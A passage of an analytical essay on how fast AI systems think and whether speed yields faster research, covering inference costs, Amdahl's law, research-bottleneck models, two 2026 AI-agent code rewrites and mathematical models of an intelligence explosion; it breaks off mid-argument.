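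Speed is expensive mainly because fewer requests can share the chips. In the time an H100 takes to read a set of parameters, it can do the arithmetic for about 300 requests, so operators process requests in batches to split the cost. A customer who rented 26 H100s at $2 an hour each and shared them with nobody would pay about $62 per million tokens to run Llama 3 70B at 234 tokens a second. Erdil estimates that a well-run shared service delivers the same model at 69 tokens a second for $0.52 per million. Most of the difference comes from idle circuits, and operators can eliminate much of it with modest batches. Large batches slow each request down, though, because the chips have more data to exchange.

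Customers pay extra for speed. To reproduce the services on offer in 2024, Erdil had to assume that buyers valued a token about eight times as much if it arrived twice as fast. Willison reported that in February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times its normal speed for six times the price. Eight months later OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol at up to eight times its normal speed, also for six times the price. At the faster speed, output costs $60 per million tokens, compared with the $10 listed in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. At that higher price, one chain running continuously at 750 tokens a second would cost $162 an hour, less than many specialists charge.

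A shortage of machines, as well as the price, limits the use of high-speed AI. A wafer has to store both the model and the working data for each user's text, so the space left over by the model limits the number of users. A Cerebras director told VentureBeat that running Kimi K2.6 kept the company from offering several other large models at the same time. The service was available only to selected businesses.

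Cerebras now tries to reserve its wafers for writing the answer, the part of the job that needs them, and leaves reading the prompt to GPUs. GPUs read prompts well because all the words are already there, so the model can process them in parallel. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, says this arrangement yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. A joint design that Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December works the same way. As GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out, the data the model computes from the prompt must now cross a network before the answer can begin.

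### Three hundred times faster than speech

People speak at about 150 words a minute. With a token at three quarters of a word, that is 3.3 tokens a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Time per token | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, standard service (from Er) | about 68 | 15 ms | 20 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (Er) | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | 225 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras (VentureBeat) | 981 | 1.0 ms | 300 times |
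| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (Willison) | 1,200 | 0.8 ms | 360 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras (Nakamura) | 4,400 | 0.2 ms | 1,300 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas (Willison) | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 5,100 times |

These ratios were measured on working machines, unlike the ratio of ten million between transistors and neurons. But they don't show that Kimi thinks 300 times as fast as a person. Speech is slow partly because of how fast the mouth can move. Epoch AI puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens a second, and Kimi is only about 100 times as fast as that. People also do a great deal of thinking that they never put into words.

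Tokens also don't represent a fixed amount of thought. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so Kimi does about 64 billion per token and the small Llama about 16 billion. At 981 tokens a second, Kimi does about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second for one chain. Erdil's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵. By that estimate, Kimi writes 300 times as fast as a person talks while doing about a sixteenth as much arithmetic per second as the brain. The brain may spend most of its effort on things other than the next word, or it may put much more thought into each word, and we can't tell which from the token rate.

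Models also differ in how many tokens they need for a task. Many reason in writing before they answer, and how much they write depends on their training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model that needs half as many tokens for the same work finishes it twice as fast, even if its token rate stays the same.

Timing a whole task gives a better measure of speed. In VentureBeat's example of a typical programming request to Kimi, with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the Cerebras service takes 5.6 seconds and the developer's own service takes 163.7. Cerebras generates 981 tokens a second, so it produces the visible answer in about half a second and spends the rest of the 5.6 seconds reading the prompt and reasoning.

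Cerebras's own tests show a gap between token speed and task speed. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore seven times as fast on the exam, although its token rate was eleven times as high. On GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work, Er reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. Professional work can include steps that a faster model does not shorten. Nakamura gives the example of Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, who had AI help with a fault in a graphics driver. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 trial patches and 18 system restarts.

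### Speed against throughput

Erdil thinks serial speed is the wrong measure. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he points out that one forward pass of a leading model took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would rather compare the total computation done by people and by AI systems. Eight billion people, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. If the world's AI systems performed many times more, he would accept that AI thought had become faster in an important sense.

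Total output is the right measure for work that divides easily, which is most of what companies sell. But the argument from fast computers is about chains of steps, each depending on the one before. For those, a better measure, though imperfect, is the number of tokens per second that one user sees.

Erdil's other objection, that speed trades against quality, is harder to answer. A model with fewer layers runs faster but thinks worse, so a speed figure means little without a measure of how good the output is. Erdil gave chess as a counterexample to a reader's claim that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, but it was a supercomputer. An ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more time to think than the best players had in order to match them. The first machine to reach human level at a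 task may therefore be slow at it.

Willison saw the trade-off when he asked OpenAI's programming models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Codex-Spark was much faster than the full GPT-5.3-Codex, but its pelican looked like an orange duck partly merged with the bicycle. The fastest model in the table is also the weakest.

But the trade-off changes over time. GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers is the same model that OpenAI serves at ordinary speed, and Cerebras reports no loss of quality. A fast service in 2026 can run a far better model than any that existed when Erdil wrote, at fifteen times the speed he calculated.

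Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, expects much more of this. The essay starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras hardware, at 1,500 tokens a second, finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. It lists ten ways to go faster, which work at different levels:

- The task can shrink. A programming language designed for AI would need far fewer tokens, and a model could plan for a user's likely replies before they arrive.
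- The model can do less. Engineers could prune its written reasoning or train it to reach the same result in a few forward passes, merge several layers into one, or let it stop early on easy tokens.
- The hardware can improve, with higher clock speeds and better cooling, chips for one model only, a network retrained into a single tangle of logic gates with no layers at all, or circuits that use light.

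Gwern would not be surprised if all these methods combined cut the task to 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster than in the demonstration. This is a guess, and the gains may not multiply, since several of the methods remove the same waste. Many of them also reduce quality, as Erdil would expect. Gwern suggests running ten fast copies and keeping the best result, which works for programs that one can test but less well for ideas that are hard to judge.

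Taalas has since tried one item on the list, building the model into the chip. Its chip ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more than nine times as fast as the 1,800 tokens a second that Cerebras reached in August 2024, though at lower precision. The demonstration that Gwern started from was already about 450 times as fast as speech. A further 150-fold speedup would make it nearly 70,000 times as fast, well past the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares derived from transistors, though part of that gain would come from writing fewer tokens rather than writing them faster. Gwern doubts that anyone will ever need complicated programs in a few milliseconds.

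## What does a thousandfold faster researcher gain?

Suppose a researcher spends 60 days of a 100-day project thinking and 40 waiting for experiments to finish, equipment to arrive and colleagues to reply. If the researcher thought a thousand times faster, the thinking would take 86 minutes. The waiting would still take 40 days, so the researcher would finish projects only about 2.5 times as fast.

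The rule behind this is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. To derive the law, call the time for the whole job 1, and let f be the share of it that becomes S times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/S. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

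speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/S)

For the 100-day project, f is 0.6 and S is 1,000, so the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.0006), or 2.496. However large S becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), or 2.5. Thinking a million times faster cuts the 86 minutes of thinking to about 5 seconds, which hardly matters in a project that lasts 40 days. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which makes the project 2.2 times as fast.

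| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Even a little waiting matters at high speeds. If thinking takes up 99.9 per cent of a 100-day project, the researcher waits for only 2.4 hours. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking also takes 2.4 hours, so the whole project is only 500 times as fast. A machine could fit a century of research into a year only in a field where waiting takes up less than 1 per cent of a human researcher's time.

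### Can a fast thinker wait less?

The usual reply is that these shares are not fixed, because people plan research around slow thought and someone who thought much faster would plan it differently. Suppose the 40 days of waiting are four experiments of ten days each, run one after another. A researcher who can do a month's thinking in 43 minutes could study the existing data more closely, find that two of the experiments are unnecessary, and run the other two at the same time. The project would then take ten days, a tenfold gain instead of 2.5.

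This is a good reply, but for the whole project to go a thousand times faster, as originally claimed, the waiting would have to fall from 40 days to 58 minutes. Better planning can remove experiments, but it can't shorten the ones that remain, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for a year.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, under the heading "returns on speed", that most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep. Nobody would leave the instruments idle if they were holding back the work, so the limit in most fields must be the researchers. Astronomy and high-energy physics are exceptions, because researchers there schedule every minute on the equipment. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, and in 2013 it was limited almost entirely by how fast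 people could think.

The idle laboratories show that there is some slack, but not much. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week uses its instruments for at most about a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. Researchers who never slept could get perhaps four times as much use out of them, or somewhat more if the instruments also stand idle during the day. After that, they would have to wait for instrument time, as the astronomers do.

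Yudkowsky argued that money would go to whatever was causing the queue. Nobody can yet buy faster brains for researchers, so there has been little reason to build much faster instruments and robots. Fast, cheap thought would create a strong reason to build them. He also acknowledged that building a new instrument takes far longer than rewriting a program. This delay could hold back an AI that was otherwise improving very quickly.

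Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could get round the delay by solving the problem of predicting protein structures by thought alone, after which molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon". AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, has since solved much of that problem, and nanotechnology has not followed. This counts only partly against his suggestion, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would know what to do with the predictions. AlphaFold also learned from many thousands of structures that people had measured in laboratories, so it did not work by thought alone.

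By 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware in an intelligence explosion. He still expected very fast minds at some stage, and doubted that the time they spent waiting would look long to people outside. He pictured a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would put most of its effort into getting a faster connection. Whether it would succeed quickly depends on the physical world as well as on how fast it thinks.

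### Why a thousand researchers are not one fast one

Amdahl's law also applies to hiring more people. S is then the number of researchers, and f is the share of the work they can divide among themselves, which is usually smaller than the share a single researcher could speed up by thinking faster.

Suppose that, of the 60 days of thinking in the example, 40 can be divided among researchers and 20 must be done in order because each idea builds on the last. A thousand researchers would finish the divisible part in about an hour, but they would still need 20 days for the rest and 40 days of waiting, so the project would take about 60 days. One researcher thinking a thousand times faster would finish in about 40 days. However, a large team with enough laboratories can run independent experiments at the same time, which faster thinking alone does not make possible.

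Yudkowsky calls the scarce resource "serial causal depth", meaning room for events to happen one after another. Engineers could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also noted that the chipmaker Intel spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though painfully, if that would have produced new chips twice as fast. Because Intel didn't, he inferred that it expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Computers have an enormous amount of serial causal depth. A nonstop conversation with one remark every five seconds would reach about a trillion remarks in 150,000 years. A single processor performs a hundred times as many steps in a day.

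Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess match to illustrate how poorly numbers can substitute for a good mind. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with the help of several strong young players. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the result less impressive. He also acknowledged that the match is a poor guide to teams of AI systems in one respect, because a skilled AI is easy to copy, while the team could not copy its best player's skill into everyone else.

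### A ceiling on useful researchers

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, turned this difference into a model of research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a contrast between research and ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least do the same thing twice and sell twice as much, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery.

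Economists' models usually allow for some waste of this kind. In these models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, which may be well below 100 per cent, however many researchers there already are. If each doubling made progress 40 per cent faster, for instance, a million times as many researchers would make it more than 800 times faster. With enough researchers, technology could then advance at any speed.

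Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

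The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. In his model, the amount of effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = the lesser of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

If a laboratory's tools allow 1,000 researchers to work usefully together, another million add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell believes that in the past the tools have usually kept up and researchers have been in short supply. Tools could become the bottleneck if AI makes researchers abundant.

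He identifies two limits in AI research itself. First, experiments have serial depth, because each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment requires improvements such as faster chips. Second, researchers cannot try every possibility at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and storing them all would take far more space than the visible universe contains.

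The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and fit their findings together. Some of this should be easier for them than for people, since new copies can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. For now, AI researchers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

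What happens after AI takes over research depends, in the model, on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of research, the usual models are right, and progress accelerates as they predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may settle at a higher rate but does not keep accelerating.

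Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He calls whether it will a barely studied empirical question, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure each team's progress over the same period. The results should show at what size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The teams need the same starting point and period because progress also slows as a problem gets harder, and that slowdown is easy to mistake for the effect of crowding.

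The ceiling is a stronger objection to predictions based on many AI researchers than to predictions based on faster ones. If each researcher thinks faster, the same number can do more without any more coordination, though the factory's engineers would still have to wait for the tests.

### Spending the savings on the slow steps

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has quantified the reply that money would go to the bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and examines how a laboratory with a fixed budget would divide its money among them. The division depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

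A number called θ (theta) describes how severe the bottlenecks are by setting how the tasks' outputs are averaged. When θ is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, the result is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them improves without limit. The ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

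In that case, Jones's formula for how much faster progress becomes is

speedup = 1 ÷ (s(1 − h(1 − g)) ÷ (g√m) + h(1 − s))²

Here s is the share of spending that goes to machines at the start, g is the share of tasks they do, m is how many times more productive they become, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards.

Suppose first that machines take over no new tasks (h = 1) but become infinitely good at the ones they have. The formula then becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s)². Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States, so Jones sets s at one third, and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the budget, because the laboratory can move the third of its money that it spent on the machines' tasks to the slow ones.

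By the same reasoning, if thinking took up 60 per cent of the 100-day project's budget as well as of its time, free and instant thought would speed the project up 6.25 times instead of 2.5. This assumes that money can shorten the waiting. It often can, by buying a second microscope or faster delivery, but buying another dish doesn't make cells grow faster. In Jones's model, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress, at least at first, which is the assumption Trammell disputes. Jones's figures are therefore likely to be too high wherever the slow steps must happen one after another.

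The development of a cancer drug illustrates what the model implies when machines also take over human tasks. Jones lists steps including finding a mutation that drives the cancer, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. He does not estimate how many of these steps AI could take over, so the table shows the speedup for several possibilities. It uses his starting values, in which machines account for a third of the spending and do half the tasks.

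| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 1,000 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 9 |
| 90% | 133 | 225 |
| 100% | 2,250 | no limit |

If most of the human work in drug development is at the bench or with patients, the first row applies, and making the machines infinitely better gains almost nothing over making them a thousand times better. Even this row is optimistic, because it assumes that every machine improves, including the microscopes and centrifuges. If AI does only half of the machines' present tasks and takes over none from people, Jones calculates that infinite intelligence speeds up progress by 44 per cent. He expects much larger gains in software and pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are thinking.

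Jones applies the model to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which millions of AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He finds that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, these systems would speed up progress less than tenfold. Progress would gain far more if they took over more tasks than if they became cleverer.

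All these results depend on θ being about −1. Jones takes that value from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median close to −1. Those estimates come from comparing teams of people, though, and machines may combine differently. His more direct evidence is that research has already had near-infinite improvements in some tasks. He says a single large statistical calculation would take him his whole life by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is convincing evidence about tools that do one thing extremely well, but weaker evidence about systems that can do most of what an economist does, which is where the large gains begin on Jones's account.

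### Two rewrites in 2026

Programming is a good place to look for those gains, because AI can do most of the tasks and needs no laboratory. In 2026 two companies used AI agents to translate large programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common errors.

Bun is a program for running and testing code written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in a post on the project's site, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), that agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days while he supervised them. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the agents made the project about 33 times as fast by the calendar, or about 100 times as fast per engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun, but the result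 is public and in use. He lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed.

The other program runs the agents in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it has more than 800,000 lines of code and that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub's own account is Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). In a passage quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026), Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two for this work, most of which a single developer did. Finishing in 14.5 weeks instead is 3.6 to 7.2 times as fast. According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens.

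| | Estimate without AI | Time taken | Gain by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun (Sumner) | 3 engineers for a year | 11 days | 33 times |
| GitHub Copilot (InfoQ, Toub) | a team for one to two years | 14.5 weeks | 3.6 to 7.2 times |

The estimates of human time are guesses by people who were pleased with the outcome, and neither company had a team do the same job by hand for comparison. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the overall conclusion.

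The two gains probably differ more because of how the companies organised the work than because of how fast the models were. Sumner replaced everything at once, while GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes that people reviewed, as the rest of the team kept adding features and releasing new versions. GitHub's approach is sensible for a product that customers are using, but it leaves many more steps that have to wait for a person.

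Bun's rewrite took 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents spent about two days writing the code and about 12 hours fixing the errors that stopped it from compiling (turning into a program the computer can run). They wrote most of the code on the first day. Sumner's hourly log records nearly 800,000 new lines that day, none of which worked yet. The remaining eight and a half days went mainly on testing and repairs. Some tests take more than a minute each, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and a single slow search could freeze it for minutes. If the writing had taken no time, the project would still have lasted nine days, and the gain would have been about 40 times instead of 33. Faster token generation would also have shortened the repairs, which required the agents to think, but not the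 tests.

The agents wrote 690 million tokens, an average of about 730 a second, or 220 times as fast as one person talks. Most of this speed came from using many agents in parallel. Fable 5's standard service writes only about 68 tokens a second, but Sumner had 64 agents running at the peak. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged 11 tokens a second, a sixth of the standard service's speed. Part of the shortfall must be because fewer agents were running at times, and part is because agents spent time waiting for files, compilers and tests.

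Sumner also ran into Trammell's ceiling. When he first set the agents to work on the whole program, they began undoing each other's changes within about two minutes. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so he settled on four copies with 16 agents on each. He also banned slow commands and the ones that caused the conflicts. Later he divided the 16,000 compiler errors among the agents by section of the program to keep them from interfering with each other. He and the agents came up with these small pieces of parallelization technology during the job.

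Bun was unusually well suited to being rewritten by agents. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the agents could use its test suite, which makes more than a million checks, to find out within minutes or hours whether their code was right. Someone doing original research has no finished version to copy and usually waits longer to find out whether an idea works. Yet even for Bun, with fast models, dozens of agents and almost nothing physical to wait for, the gain was 33-fold, far short of a thousandfold.

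## Can a self-improving process keep getting faster?

The simplest model of self-improvement is Yudkowsky's from 1996, in which machines double their speed after two years, then after another year, then after another six months, and reach infinite speed after a total of four years. Chalmers and Ord both trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff.

Solomonoff's own model is a little different. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) let the number of researchers grow instead of their speed. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when human computer scientists work alone, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. Two equations describe the loop:

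dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and k is 0.17, which gives the four-year doubling. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still. The community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. The time therefore grows less than fivefold when the budget is cut a hundredfold.

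Solomonoff thought 0.1 a reasonable value, but he didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His main doubt was whether computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had always depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

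Chip designers have used computers for decades without setting off such a loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explains that this is because computing power is not the bottleneck for Intel's engineers. He guesses that giving them much faster computers would shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. In Solomonoff's model, by contrast, the machines do the engineers' work.

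### How much improvement does the loop need?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did for a long time. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec then tested how far he could weaken these assumptions before speed no longer became infinite.

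He considered this too optimistic, because a new invention often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. So he tried making computing power proportional to knowledge, and growth became exponential. When he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, he was surprised to find that knowledge again reached infinity in a finite time. The square is plausible, because it results if each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

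Ord describes Moravec's result in terms of generations of machines, each of which designs the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years over this, and later ones take less time in proportion to their speed. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, the total time is

2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) years

which grows without limit. About 83 generations fit into the first ten years, and speed grows exponentially. If the tenth generation is instead a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth ten thousand times, the total is

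2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

and infinitely many generations fit into it. The hundred-and-first generation is then only 2 per cent faster than the hundredth. Improvements can therefore shrink a great deal, in percentage terms, and still add up to a runaway loop, so long as nothing except thinking speed determines how long a generation takes.

### The growth equation

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research bottlenecks) introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

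dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of the software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do with it, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
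- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth rate.

With a fixed human staff, growth in A gradually slows down. Full automation changes this because the researchers are now software too. A stock of chips C, running software of quality A, supplies an amount of labour L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

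dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Better software supplies more researchers, but it also means the easier ideas have already been found. The parameters λ and β measure the strength of these two effects.

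Most writers combine them into one number, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. Before automation, one can estimate r from past growth. If software improves at a steady percentage rate while the research staff grows, L^λ must be growing at the same rate as A^β, so A grows r times as fast as L. If the staff grows by 20 per cent a year and software quality by 30 per cent, r is about 1.5. Trammell's article for Epoch AI describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode.

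Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two outcomes with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total.

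In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling time of one month. Forethought works through similar cases.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 32-fold improvement in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold improvement each year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | infinite after 9.2 months |
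| 2 | 0.71 times | infinite after 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | infinite after 2.7 months |

Even the case that fizzles involves a year of very fast progress, as Forethought points out.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write the difference between λ and β as β(r − 1), so β matters too. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2, as in the table, but each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the last, and the series takes 15 months instead of 3.4.

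Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, and the two are equal when β is 1, but they can differ otherwise. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. From here on, r means λ/β.

The equation treats λ and β as constants even though A may grow by many orders of magnitude, and λ in particular may not stay constant. Ord takes λ to be at most 1. Solomonoff didn't use the symbol, but he suspected that λ would be higher for machines. He argued that human scientists share their ideas through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so a machine n times as large should be much more than n times as productive. By contrast, λ is effectively zero in a laboratory that has reached Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers, and progress stops accelerating no matter how slowly ideas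 get harder to find.

The equation also holds the stock of chips fixed and leaves out the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two more loops, in which advances in one field of research help others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research produces infinite growth within six years.

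### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

In all these models, growth that accelerates also becomes infinite at a definite date, because the models raise A to a power. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent above 1 has this effect. If A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every year, it becomes infinite after about 14 years with an exponent of 1.1 and after about 144 years with an exponent of 1.01.

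Other equations accelerate without ever reaching infinity. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, every doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and because the sum of that series has no limit, A is finite on every date. A grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. If dA/dt is instead proportional to a power of A greater than 1, every doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion and have a finite sum.

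Ord thinks this form is plausible if each AI researcher benefits a little from all the others, so that individual productivity rises with the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested something similar in a discussion with Moravec. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) quotes Kurzweil's example of the internet, whose value to any one user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. But the middle ground is narrow, since Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring back the infinity.

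Few people who use such models expect a real infinity. Sandberg compares the models to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities and are very useful away from them. But the models don't show when they will fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. Li and colleagues note that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the real population has not fitted it since 1970.

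A measure of AI can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. This becomes infinite when the system makes no mistakes, which is an ordinary achievement on a narrow set of tasks.

### Real loops turn in steps

Ord's main objection to these models is that their equations assume each improvement in software immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company must finish a better system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time.

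The difference is easy to see with a very explosive equation, dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1 and time runs in months, A becomes infinite after one month. Now suppose that the loop turns once a month, and that each turn adds the square of A. The values are then

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is much faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite. A year contains only twelve turns, and each adds a finite amount.

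An infinite result therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that A becomes infinite by some date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

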